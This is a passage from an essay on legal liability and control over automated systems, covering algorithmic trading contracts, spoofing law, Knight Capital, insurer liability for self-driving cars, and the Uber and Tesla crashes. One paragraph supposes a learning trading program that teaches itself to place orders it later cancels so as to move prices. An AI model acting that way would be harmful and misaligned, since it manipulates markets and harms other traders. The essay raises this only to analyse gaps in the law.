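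The majority's test could still apply to a developer who saw the absurd price in a simulation and used the program anyway, since it covers what he knew up to the time of the trade. But that gives firms a reason not to test their programs. A court could remove this incentive by asking what the developer would have found with reasonable testing. Mance's question would also work, because it doesn't depend on where the price came from. But traders who thought they had a binding contract might then lose it if a judge later decided that the price was too good.

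The same difficulty arises with market manipulation. In the United States, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader placed it intending to cancel it. If a program learns by itself that cancelled orders move prices in its favour, a prosecutor may struggle to find anyone who had that intention. EU and British rules on market abuse are easier to apply here because they also cover orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand, whatever the trader intended. Under these rules, the firm is liable even if nobody deserves blame.

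Someone would still be responsible for a learning program's contracts. B2C2 would be a party to the trades however its program had chosen the price, and it would have to pay for any losses. The gap is in one legal test, which legislators or judges can change.

### Whether liability shows control

The law can almost always make someone liable for harm, but liability does not prove that the person had control, so it is not enough to support the delegation view. Liability can have three bases. Someone may be liable because she had control and used it badly, like a commander who orders an unlawful attack. Someone may be liable because she should have had control and did not. Knight Capital, for example, paid $12 million because it had failed to keep control of its orders. And someone may be liable only because the law needs a reliable person to pay. A British insurer has no influence over how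 a self-driving car brakes, yet it must compensate the person the car hits.

A person can also be liable for a machine while having too little power over it, as Elish warned. Holding that person liable makes it look as if somebody was in control. The tracing condition is stricter than the law usually is, because it requires one person both to understand the system and to accept responsibility for its effects. Vasquez's conviction would not mean that Uber had met this condition, because she knew that the car might fail but not that its software would discard a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified them.

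Liability can still help create control. A company that must pay for every crash has a reason to find faults early, and a manager who might pay a fine has a reason to ask whether the kill switch works. The incentive is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the machine and the cost is large enough to make the change worthwhile. After the crash in Key Largo, for example, McGee could promise not to pick up a dropped phone while driving again, but only Tesla could stop Autopilot from working on roads like that one.
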